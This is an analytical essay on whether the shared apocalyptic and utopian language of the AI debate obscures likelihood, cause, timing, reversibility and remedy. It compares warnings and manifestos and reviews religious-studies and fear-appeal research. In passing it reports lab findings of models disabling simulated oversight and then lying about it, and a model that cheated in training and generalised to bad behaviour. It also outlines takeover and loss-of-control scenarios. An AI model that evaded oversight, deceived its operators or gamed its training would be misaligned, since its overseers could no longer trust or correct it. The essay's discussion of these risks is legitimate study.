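# How the Language of Doom and Utopia Affects AI Risk Communication

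## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a doom message is a warning that AI may kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. A utopian message is a promise that AI will bring abundance, cure most disease or free people from ordinary human limits. Both tend to include claims that a threshold is coming, that everything is at stake and that very little time remains. Some critics argue that this shared language hides distinctions lawmakers need, such as how likely a harm is and what would cause it. This argument is the distortion claim, and it is usually stated so vaguely that it has to be broken into parts before it can be tested.

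### Who sends the messages

Some of the plainest doom messages come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its statement of the problem includes the line "ASI will be able to destroy us". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's statement with the manifestos of two rival camps. The texts it compares include the 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

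MIRI writes for the general public and also talks to politicians. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes dinners with elected officials and approaches to national security professionals. In his manifesto, Andreessen rallies entrepreneurs and engineers and presents regulators and sceptics as the obstacle. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, uses the popular names for the camps, "doomers" and "accelerationists", and observes that both sincerely believe their advice could affect countless future humans.

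The camps overlap more than their names suggest. Yudkowsky is probably the best-known person warning of extinction, yet his ambitions for humanity include "perfect health, immortality", according to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by Adam Becker. He wants the utopia but thinks we are on course to die before reaching it.

### Language about last things

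Eschatology is the part of religious thought that deals with the end of the world, the final judgment, and what comes after. Eschatological language describes a final threshold that will destroy the world or transform it permanently, and it need not mention God. An essay in The Immanent Frame (2026), a forum on religion and secularism, points out the creed-like "we believe" repeated throughout Andreessen's manifesto.

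Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lists six stages in millenarian stories, in which a cataclysm comes before an ideal age. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival becomes uncertain, a higher power intervenes, and a perfect order begins. In Thelot's AI version, mass unemployment is the time of trials, a superintelligence with the wrong goals is the mortal danger, and the researcher who works out how to give it the right goals is the saviour. The fit is loose because Thelot has to combine the optimists' promise of escape from the body with the pessimists' mortal danger to fill the list. A message that predicts only doom covers just the first four stages.

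In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan agrees that both camps believe in a coming threshold but points out a deeper difference. A religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves a physical universe with nobody in it to value anything. Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy", but this doesn't follow. A warning about an approaching asteroid would also fit most of the six stages, and that would not be evidence about the asteroid's orbit. Moynihan concludes more modestly that the religious echoes do not show that the danger is unreal but are a reason to watch for distortion in how people frame it, which I think is easier to defend.

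### Five distinctions

A lawmaker who hears that AI could end humanity still has to find out:

1. how likely the harm is, as against how bad it would be;
2. what would cause it;
3. when it would come;
4. whether anyone could reverse it;
5. what action would reduce it.

People often conflate likelihood and severity, and the word "risk" makes this easier. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four meanings of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in the last sense is $5,000. The figure that AI researchers call p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is a risk only in the sense of probability. An answer of "10%" doesn't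 specify a cause, date or remedy.

Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A lawmaker who takes "existential" to mean "everybody dies" would therefore misunderstand the term, which also includes a world in which everyone is alive but people have permanently lost their say over the future.

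The main contrast in timing is between the larger dangers and immediate harms, which AI already causes or could cause soon, such as bias, fraud, job loss or harm to children. The timing of the larger dangers is often unknown. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for an international group of governments, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers to prepare for loss of control as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain".

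Reversibility is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues define the scenarios that worry them as ones where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between the two, because a government can plan a recovery in the first case but only prevention in the second. The paper notes that even the impossible cases would not always mean extinction. In some, people would survive but be permanently marginalized.

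### Three meanings of "AI could end humanity"

A terrorist might use an AI system to engineer a disease. This is misuse, harm that people do with AI as a tool. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They add that it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits attackers. A law suited to this risk would require tests and safeguards before release. It would pay special attention to open-weight models, because anyone can download their internal parameters and nobody can recall them afterwards. It might also regulate the sale of laboratory supplies.

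An AI system might escape human control by acting against its operators' wishes and becoming impossible to stop, which is what "loss of control" usually means. Bengio and colleagues say this requires a system that can undermine human control, has a tendency to do so, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, treats such results as evidence about component abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause full loss of control. A law suited to this risk would require tests for deception and self-copying, limit the access and permissions that agents receive, and perhaps halt some kinds of development, whereas policing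 laboratory supplies would do nothing to prevent it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, through ordinary incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such route, in which AI displaces workers until many cannot afford to live. The AI systems in this scenario could all be doing what their owners asked, so a law against runaway systems would not apply. The remedies lie in how societies bring AI into the economy and meet people's basic needs, so taxes and welfare would matter more than testing standards.

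These readings overlap. The Singapore Consensus uses "loss of control" both for systems that actively undermine control and for people who passively cede it, which puts the escape and the slow loss under one label. It also notes that someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Some remedies also address more than one danger. An international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which MIRI wants, would reduce the danger from both new pathogen-making tools and escape, so someone who favours a halt may reasonably care less about which catastrophe comes first. But a halt might not prevent the slow loss, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that it needs no breakthrough.

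Kasirzadeh draws the most careful distinction between sudden and slow catastrophe. The *decisive* hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by one misaligned superintelligence, that kill humanity or cripple it beyond recovery. The *accumulative* hypothesis holds that many smaller disruptions build up and reinforce one another, eroding the resilience of societies until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

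The paper illustrates the accumulative path with an imagined 2040. Fakes have polluted public information, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single step would have ended civilisation on its own. The scenario differs a little from gradual disempowerment, where the erosion of human influence is itself the disaster, even if no crash follows.

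Kasirzadeh argues that the two hypotheses imply different kinds of governance. Decisive risk requires central control like that used against nuclear proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a co-ordinated emergency response. Accumulative risk requires many bodies to watch many sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh recommends combining the two approaches in tiers. The accumulative view also makes it harder to separate people who worry about extinction from those who worry about present harms, because on that view fraud, surveillance and job loss contribute to the catastrophe.

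Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This supports the claim that shocks travel fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example because the world recovered from it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, and argues that such accounts share an assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The distinction is still useful despite these objections, because a legislator can see that a treaty on superintelligence would miss the accumulative path without thinking that path likely.

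### Three steps that evidence can test

Critics have complained about the language of the AI debate for a few years, but their complaints differ. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) deplores "a cacophony of coded language" because the factions contradict each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reproduces, object to the tendency of both extremes to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Oldenburg and Papyshev come closest to the distortion claim. They find that each of the three texts they study makes the future depend on one radical intervention, and argue that this oversimplifies the problem and hides other courses of action.

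Put as a chain, the claim says:

1. Doom messages and utopian messages use the same language.
2. People who hear that language lose the five distinctions.
3. Policy is worse as a result.

Reading a fair sample of texts can show whether the camps use the same language. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text per camp. Their third text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present injustice and predicts neither doom nor paradise. If it has the same structure, that structure is not unique to predictions of doom or utopia. Yglesias (2024) raises a separate doubt in *What the AI debate is really about*, that relatively few people with safety concerns actually say humanity is doomed. A good test would include ordinary warnings as well as the strongest ones, and check whether each gives a probability, a cause, a date and a remedy, since equally urgent texts can differ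 in whether they tell readers what to do.

The most direct psychological evidence about what hearers lose comes from framing experiments, in which researchers give randomly assigned groups different versions of a message and compare their answers. Older research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, is also relevant. A central idea in that research is efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one can take it. Opinion polls can track salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, but they cannot easily show which message affected the ranking. Message tests, which campaigns usually commission to learn what an audience finds persuasive, need careful interpretation because a message can persuade people while leaving them confused about causes. Experiments can also directly test the distraction hypothesis,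 a narrower version of the worry, which holds that talk of existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms.

The link to policy is the hardest to test. A VentureBeat column raises the possibility that "tech prophets" who influence policymakers will produce rules aimed at an unlikely apocalypse or utopia while bias, misinformation and changes in work go unaddressed. Researchers can check the wording of laws and official reports to see whether the distinctions are kept. Nuclear and climate messaging have longer histories to study, and the extinction warnings of September 2026 are a recent case. But when a bad law follows an apocalyptic speech, lobbying may have influenced it more than the speech did. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how these ideas enter policymakers' thinking, and leave the question to future interviews.

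The claim fails if any step in the chain is false. For example, if people who hear doom messages can still distinguish how likely a harm is, what would cause it and what could be done about it, then the similarity of style may interest historians of religion but matters little for risk communication.

### The case for extreme words

If the stakes really are extreme, then extreme language is accurate and softer language is misleading. Soares argues this forcefully, and his main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought politicians understandably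 took it for an attempt to protect big firms in a normal young industry, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. His other evidence is the reception of the book, which is blunt. The authors asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That counts against the idea that blunt talk repels serious people, though the sample is small, and people who read the whole book get the causes and remedies along with the alarm, unlike people who see only the title.

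The argument from accuracy works against the charge of exaggeration but less well against the charge of omission, since "everyone will die" could be true and still leave out how, when and what to do. But one of Soares's anecdotes suggests that a message can be both extreme and specific. At a dinner, the boldest concern the other guests raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that the greater worry was AI improving itself until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. That warning is extreme, and it includes a cause, a severity and a timeframe.

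## What the texts say: warnings and promises compared

The official at Soares's dinner gave a cause, a severity and a timeframe in one remark. Only reading the published warnings and promises can show whether they also include all three, and whether the two camps really use the same language.

The shortest warning is a single sentence from May 2023, which calls for reducing the danger of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The bluntest warning is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

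The promises include Andreessen's manifesto and two essays by Altman, *The Intelligence Age* (2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written both kinds of text. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) covers the benefits of AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) the dangers. The investor Peter Thiel is harder to classify. In four lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the tyrant who, in Christian tradition, rules shortly before the end of the world.

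If these texts all use eschatological language, each should describe a threshold, little time left, total stakes, a group of people who can make the difference, and a way out.

### Thresholds and deadlines

Amodei defines his threshold more exactly than anyone else. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote this definition for the hopeful essay and repeated it, point by point, in the warning. No other two of these texts share wording so closely, and the repetition does no obvious harm. A legislator can argue about whether a particular system meets the definition, which is harder to do with a word like "singularity".

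Yudkowsky and Soares put their threshold at superintelligence and hold that nobody could undo a mistake made there. Altman places the threshold in the past, opening *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Andreessen doesn't really have a threshold. He imagines intelligence, energy and abundance feeding one another indefinitely, and Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the population could reach 50 billion or more as people settle other planets. This is an old kind of story about progress, with no end point. The 2023 sentence has no threshold either.

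The deadlines vary even more. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and he expected the largest benefits in the 5 to 10 years after that. In a 2026 essay he wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further, with a "very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but he expects systems more capable than everyone sooner than that. He explains in a footnote that the social effects may lag behind the technology. The body of the essay is more urgent in tone. He writes that he feels "the clock ticking down", and he ends with "We have no time to lose."

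Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or ten. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky telling a Guardian journalist that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, then adding that it could be two years or ten. His book with Soares gives no date because they think the outcome is predictable but the timing isn't. Andreessen and the 2023 signatories don't mention a deadline either. Three of the most quoted texts in the genre therefore lack the short countdown that critics treat as typical of it.

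### The stakes and the people who can act

The 2023 sentence and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book present the stakes as total, and Amodei comes close to doing the same. He writes that humanity will either build a beautiful society or "succumb to slavery and destruction", and that the result depends on "our spirit and our soul". He calls the present period a "rite of passage" and imagines the same test taking place on thousands of other planets. Yet he also warns readers, a few paragraphs into the essay, against thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way.

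Andreessen also sees high stakes, but he fears stagnation, and he counts every death that faster AI development would have prevented as "a form of murder". Altman mostly plays the stakes down. The word "gentle" in his title refers to his prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, even though whole classes of jobs will have disappeared.

The clearest example of a chosen people is the builders in Andreessen's manifesto, who he says will become "technological supermen". Schwarz, in *Conjuring the End*, notes that the things Andreessen lists under the heading "The Enemy" include statism, bureaucracy, ethics and sustainability. Andreessen denies that he is a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and it is hard to see how a text with supermen and an enemy could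 avoid the label.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe no such elite. They look to governments, and MIRI accuses the AI companies and the research community of not treating the problem seriously. Amodei dislikes the idea of a chosen group and complains about AI leaders, including company heads, who talk as if they were each "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In the later essay he gives insiders the smaller job of telling the truth about the situation, and then asks policymakers, companies and citizens to act on it.

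In his lectures, Thiel uses far more religious language than anyone else discussed here, and he uses it against the people whom critics usually accuse of apocalyptic thinking. The lectures were off the record, and the public knows them mostly through recordings that reached newspapers, so any account of them is less secure than a reading of a published essay. His main argument is that a modern Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety from it, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as people of this type. The danger he describes is a world government created by fear, and on this view a message of doom is one of the signs of the end.

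### The same ending from different causes

The texts are less alike on causes and remedies. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will have reason to disempower or kill humanity, "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", because keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve its goals. On this account, almost any goal leads to this outcome, and the only safe course is not to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to enforce a worldwide halt by treaty.

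Amodei agrees that a powerful AI could take over the world, but he rejects this explanation of why it would. As he describes it, if developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, the model may learn to seek power in general and then do so in the real world. He objects that people mistake this loose argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

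He lists his own examples of how AI could go wrong. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for what they have done to animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to beat all the other players. He supports the general worry with laboratory results. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided it was a "bad person", and began to behave badly in other ways. Changing the instruction to allow cheating solved the problem.

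He therefore argues that developers should shape a model's character in training, learn to interpret its internal workings, monitor its behaviour and publish what they find. He wants governments to start with laws that require transparency, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and to pass stronger rules if stronger evidence emerges. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for these proposals than for its warnings.

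Amodei treats loss of control as one of five separate dangers. The others are terrorists using AI, governments or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects that nobody can list in advance. He gives a specific cause for the terrorist danger. At present, the people able to release a plague tend to be highly trained scientists with good careers to lose, so ability and motive rarely go together. An AI that can talk anybody through the work would give that ability to people who have the motive. He also admits that the remedies conflict with one another. Taking time over safety may let authoritarian states catch up, and a heavy-handed response to bioterrorism could end in a surveillance state.

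The distortion claim looks weakest here. Yudkowsky and Amodei both warn of extinction, but a lawmaker who read them carefully would find different diagnoses and incompatible programmes. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

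The promises also explain how they might come true, and Amodei makes the most serious attempt. He borrows from economics the idea of a limiting factor, as when an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He argues that intelligence will speed up some work a great deal and other work hardly at all, because experiments take time, data can be scarce, some systems are chaotic and laws restrict what people can do. In biology, he thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times faster. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool taken from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of the natural version since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see how they could use it.

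Any of these steps could be wrong, and a biologist could say which. Andreessen gives critics much less to dispute, because he offers the same mechanism, markets plus technology, for every material problem.

### Scoring the texts

The table compares the texts on the five distinctions. For the promises, likelihood and severity become the chance and the size of the benefit.

| Text | How likely, as against how large | Cause | When | Reversible? | Action |
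|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety sentence | Size only | None | None | Implied by "extinction" | A "global priority", with no measure named |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Specific | No date | No, and the authors argue why | Worldwide halt |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Several dangers, no odds | Specific, five kinds | Perhaps 1–2 years, with doubts | Touched on | Specific, for each danger |
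| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Open that it may be wrong, no odds | Specific | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Not discussed | A little, such as better clinical trials |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Size only | General | None | Not discussed | Build more, regulate less |
| Altman's essays | Size, with hedged dates | General | Within years | Not discussed | Make AI safe, then cheap and widespread |
| Thiel's lectures | Size only | Fear leading to world government | None | Implied by the story | Resist global control |

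The scores are judgements, and another reader might change some of them slightly. Length also accounts for much of the difference, since 22 words are too few to explain five dangers. Even so, the most extreme text is not the vaguest. Yudkowsky and Soares score higher than Andreessen or Altman on cause, reversibility and action, and much higher than the mild, institutional sentence of 2023.

That sentence is deliberately vague. It names no cause, so people who disagreed about the cause could all sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers said in a preamble that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they wanted to open up discussion. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, sent reporters a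 list of ways AI could do harm on this scale, beginning with new bioweapons. But people quote the sentence rather than the list, so a lawmaker who saw only the sentence would not have seen any of these causes.

The texts are weakest on likelihood, and none gives a probability that a lawmaker could use. Yudkowsky and Soares come nearest, but they claim only to know what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and they put no number on whether somebody will. Amodei is careful about causes, but he writes of his concerns, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He later calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure. He also says that the odds of getting through are good, without saying whether "good" means 60% or 99%, which a policymaker would want to know when deciding how much to spend.

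On this evidence, the distortion claim holds for likelihood in nearly every text, but for causes and remedies in only a few. The missing probabilities may have little to do with religious style, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate them.

### What scholars of religion and technology find

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci identified four features that popular science books by roboticists and AI researchers, including Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, share with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. They divide the world into two opposed sides, express alienation from the world as it is, predict a transcendent new world that will end the division, and promise purified bodies to the people who will live there. In the AI books, evolution or technological progress takes the place of God.

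Andreessen fits Geraci's four features surprisingly well. He describes two sides and begins from alienation. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023) reports that his opening line is "We are being lied to". He also promises a far superior way of living, with supermen to enjoy it. The 2023 sentence fits none of the features. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning describes an ending with no new world or purified bodies, though Yudkowsky's private hopes for immortality would supply both. Geraci was describing a literature of promise, so critics who apply his term to doom messages are stretching it to cover texts without that promise. Moynihan's contrast between extinction and a religious apocalypse supports this point.

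Lagerkvist and her colleagues argue for a closer resemblance. They read tweets, interviews, books and news stories using the methods of biblical scholarship, and conclude that AI's public figures re-enact the role of the Hebrew prophets without meaning to. They compare the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear of a universe of "utter darkness" to Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. They also show that one person can make both promises and warnings. In February 2022 Altman tweeted that people could colonise space and cure all human diseases, and in May 2023 he signed the extinction sentence.

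This second finding is well supported because it rests on dated statements that anyone can look up. The prophetic reading is less well supported. The researchers started with figures prominent in the world's press in 2023, searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", and paid particular attention to passages that showed the rhetorical strategies they had chosen to examine. A search like that will find apocalyptic language whether it is common or rare. The researchers say they did not aim for a comprehensive analysis.

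Some of the parallels are also too easy to draw. They treat Altman's phrases "I think" and "we'll see in the coming years" as an echo of the biblical seers, whose Hebrew titles come from verbs for seeing. They concede that this may sound "rather generic and commonplace", but answer that it matters who is speaking. An economist forecasting inflation also speaks with authority about the coming years, though. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If both accepting and refusing the title count as evidence, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

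Oldenburg and Papyshev use a plainer method, and their results are more useful for the distortion claim. They compare MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on the future each envisions, the social order and values behind it, the role of science and technology, and how much room each leaves for human choice.

The texts differ on three of the four dimensions. MIRI's idea of a good future starts with survival, Andreessen's with growth, and DAIR's with justice for marginalised communities. In MIRI's account everyone loses, including the people who control the AI for a while, because power eventually passes to the systems themselves. Andreessen puts builders first, and DAIR wants affected communities to take part in research and be paid for it. MIRI treats science as something humans could lose control of, Andreessen treats it as the source of nearly everything good,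 and DAIR treats it as a political activity that people can sometimes refuse to carry out.

The texts are alike only on the fourth dimension. In each, the future depends on one radical intervention: a global off-switch in MIRI's, free markets in Andreessen's and grassroots organising in DAIR's. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "critical juncture" logic and regard it as a kind of determinism.

This may be the strongest scholarly evidence for a shared language, but it has two problems. First, DAIR's text has the same structure, which suggests that manifestos in general have it, since people write them to say that things will go badly unless readers do what the author wants. Second, the word "determinism" is doubtful, because a warning can be conditional. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious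 studies at the University of Chicago, observes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that apocalyptic religion and AI warnings both tend to contain an "if" clause, under which at least some people can be spared. Lagerkvist and her colleagues say the same of the biblical prophets, whose warnings meant there was still a chance to avert disaster. A forecast with an "if" implies that action matters, and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If".

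Schwarz goes further than the others. She calls the accelerationists and the effective altruists, a movement that has put much of its effort into preventing AI catastrophe, "two sides of the same quasi-spiritual coin". As evidence, she cites the "Apocalypse Ball" that Thiel's investment firm held in October 2024, which invited both "the most dedicated doomers" and the "techno-utopians" to yell at each other. She attributes the likeness to commercial interests, since both camps have money in AI and talk of doom or salvation raises the price of the product. However, she sorts people roughly. She places Altman among the accelerationists, which doesn't explain why he signed the extinction sentence.

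Several of these scholars also make claims about influence. Schwarz writes that such narratives "hold enormous sway", and Lagerkvist and her colleagues write that prophetic speech changes the perceptions, beliefs and behaviour of the people who hear it. They may well be right, but they studied texts and speakers, not audiences. Close reading can show that a sentence lacks a date, but not that readers failed to notice or went on to confuse an engineered virus with a rogue machine.

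Amodei makes a similar claim about policy. He says that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that this led to a backlash and political gridlock. His own account makes this hard to establish, because he also blames the trillions of dollars at stake for the failure of even simple measures. Money on that scale might have produced the same gridlock even if every warning had been sober.

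### Is "religious" an argument?

In a footnote, Amodei, who has written both a promise and a warning, says that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are both unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". That is nearly the distortion claim. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of possible actions and attacking anyone who speaks too plainly.

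Mowshowitz has a point about the word "doomerism", which Amodei stretches to cover two different things. One is the belief that doom is inevitable, which evidence could count against. The other is a quasi-religious way of thinking. A person can hold a pessimistic forecast for ordinary technical reasons, and criticizing how they think does not address those reasons. People who work on AI alignment often object to this kind of criticism. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists "pseudo-religious", "fearmongering" and "fetish" among the labels that alignment researchers regard as pejoratives used in place of arguments.

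The resemblance is still a reason to look for distortion in a forecast, as Moynihan says. Lagerkvist and her colleagues end with the best test, taken from the Hebrew Bible, which treats failed predictions as one mark of a false prophet. The test is less helpful for predictions of extinction, since nobody would survive to confirm a correct one.

### Positions outside the two camps

Bristow and her colleagues wrote about a different dispute, between researchers who focus on present harms and those who worry about uncontrollable AI. It intensified in March 2023, when an open letter called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and other researchers objected that the letter drew attention away from harm the industry was already causing.

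They argue that this division is a caricature. Members of both groups think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities, want stronger regulation, and support many of the same proposals. People who don't predict extinction also worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo later. The real disagreements are over many separate questions, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether a race between countries makes certain outcomes unavoidable. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the rest. The two groups' fundamental disagreement is mostly about how likely AI is to escape control, and most of the texts in the table leave out that likelihood.

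Dividing views into doom and utopia leaves out even more people. Oldenburg and Papyshev needed a third category for DAIR, and Amodei belongs to both sides. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described another position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will.

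They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, which AI does very well, and open-ended tasks, which it does much worse. They want governments to reform institutions, and they regard society's general resilience as the most neglected protection against AI's risks.

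They describe large stakes and propose a remedy, but they don't predict a single day on which everything changes. They may underestimate how quickly events could move if AI research does speed itself up, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that resilience is no help against something much cleverer than everyone. The two sides can argue about these causes and speeds without mentioning the end of the world.

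## What risk research predicts about extreme messages

A warning that leaves out the odds or the remedy does not mislead readers who notice the gap or can fill it themselves. Psychologists have studied for decades when people do this, mostly with messages about smoking, vaccines, driving and contaminated water. Of the five distinctions, their work mainly addresses how likely a harm is and what action would reduce it. They have paid much less attention to whether frightened people confuse one cause with another.

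### Threat first, then efficacy

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages usually persuade people but sometimes have no effect or the opposite effect. She introduced the model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) and described it step by step in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

People who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear makes them judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

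How people respond to a frightening message depends on perceived efficacy, meaning whether they think they can do something that will reduce the danger. A person who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen tries to control the danger by buying sunscreen. A person who thinks it is too late for sunscreen tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. The greater the perceived threat, the stronger either reaction is.

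Witte calls the moment when threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. If people have moderate faith in a remedy, describing a greater threat makes them more willing to act until they reach that point, after which they give up. A writer who describes the threat in more extreme language without making the remedy more believable could therefore lose readers whom a milder version would have persuaded.

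One of her examples comes from France after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. European authorities were assuring people that their own reactors were safe, which addressed the threat, but most people polled near two French nuclear sites wanted to hear about efficacy. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity.

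Witte adds that when a message offers no remedy, people fall back on what they already believe. Most smokers have some idea of how to quit, but few people have any prior belief about how to stop an AI system from escaping control. On her theory, the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 should therefore produce a good deal of avoidance, because it proposes no measure. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt, but no ordinary reader can carry one out, and many will doubt that governments would agree to it. Legislators have more reason to feel capable, since drafting bills is part of their job.

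### What happens when researchers frighten people

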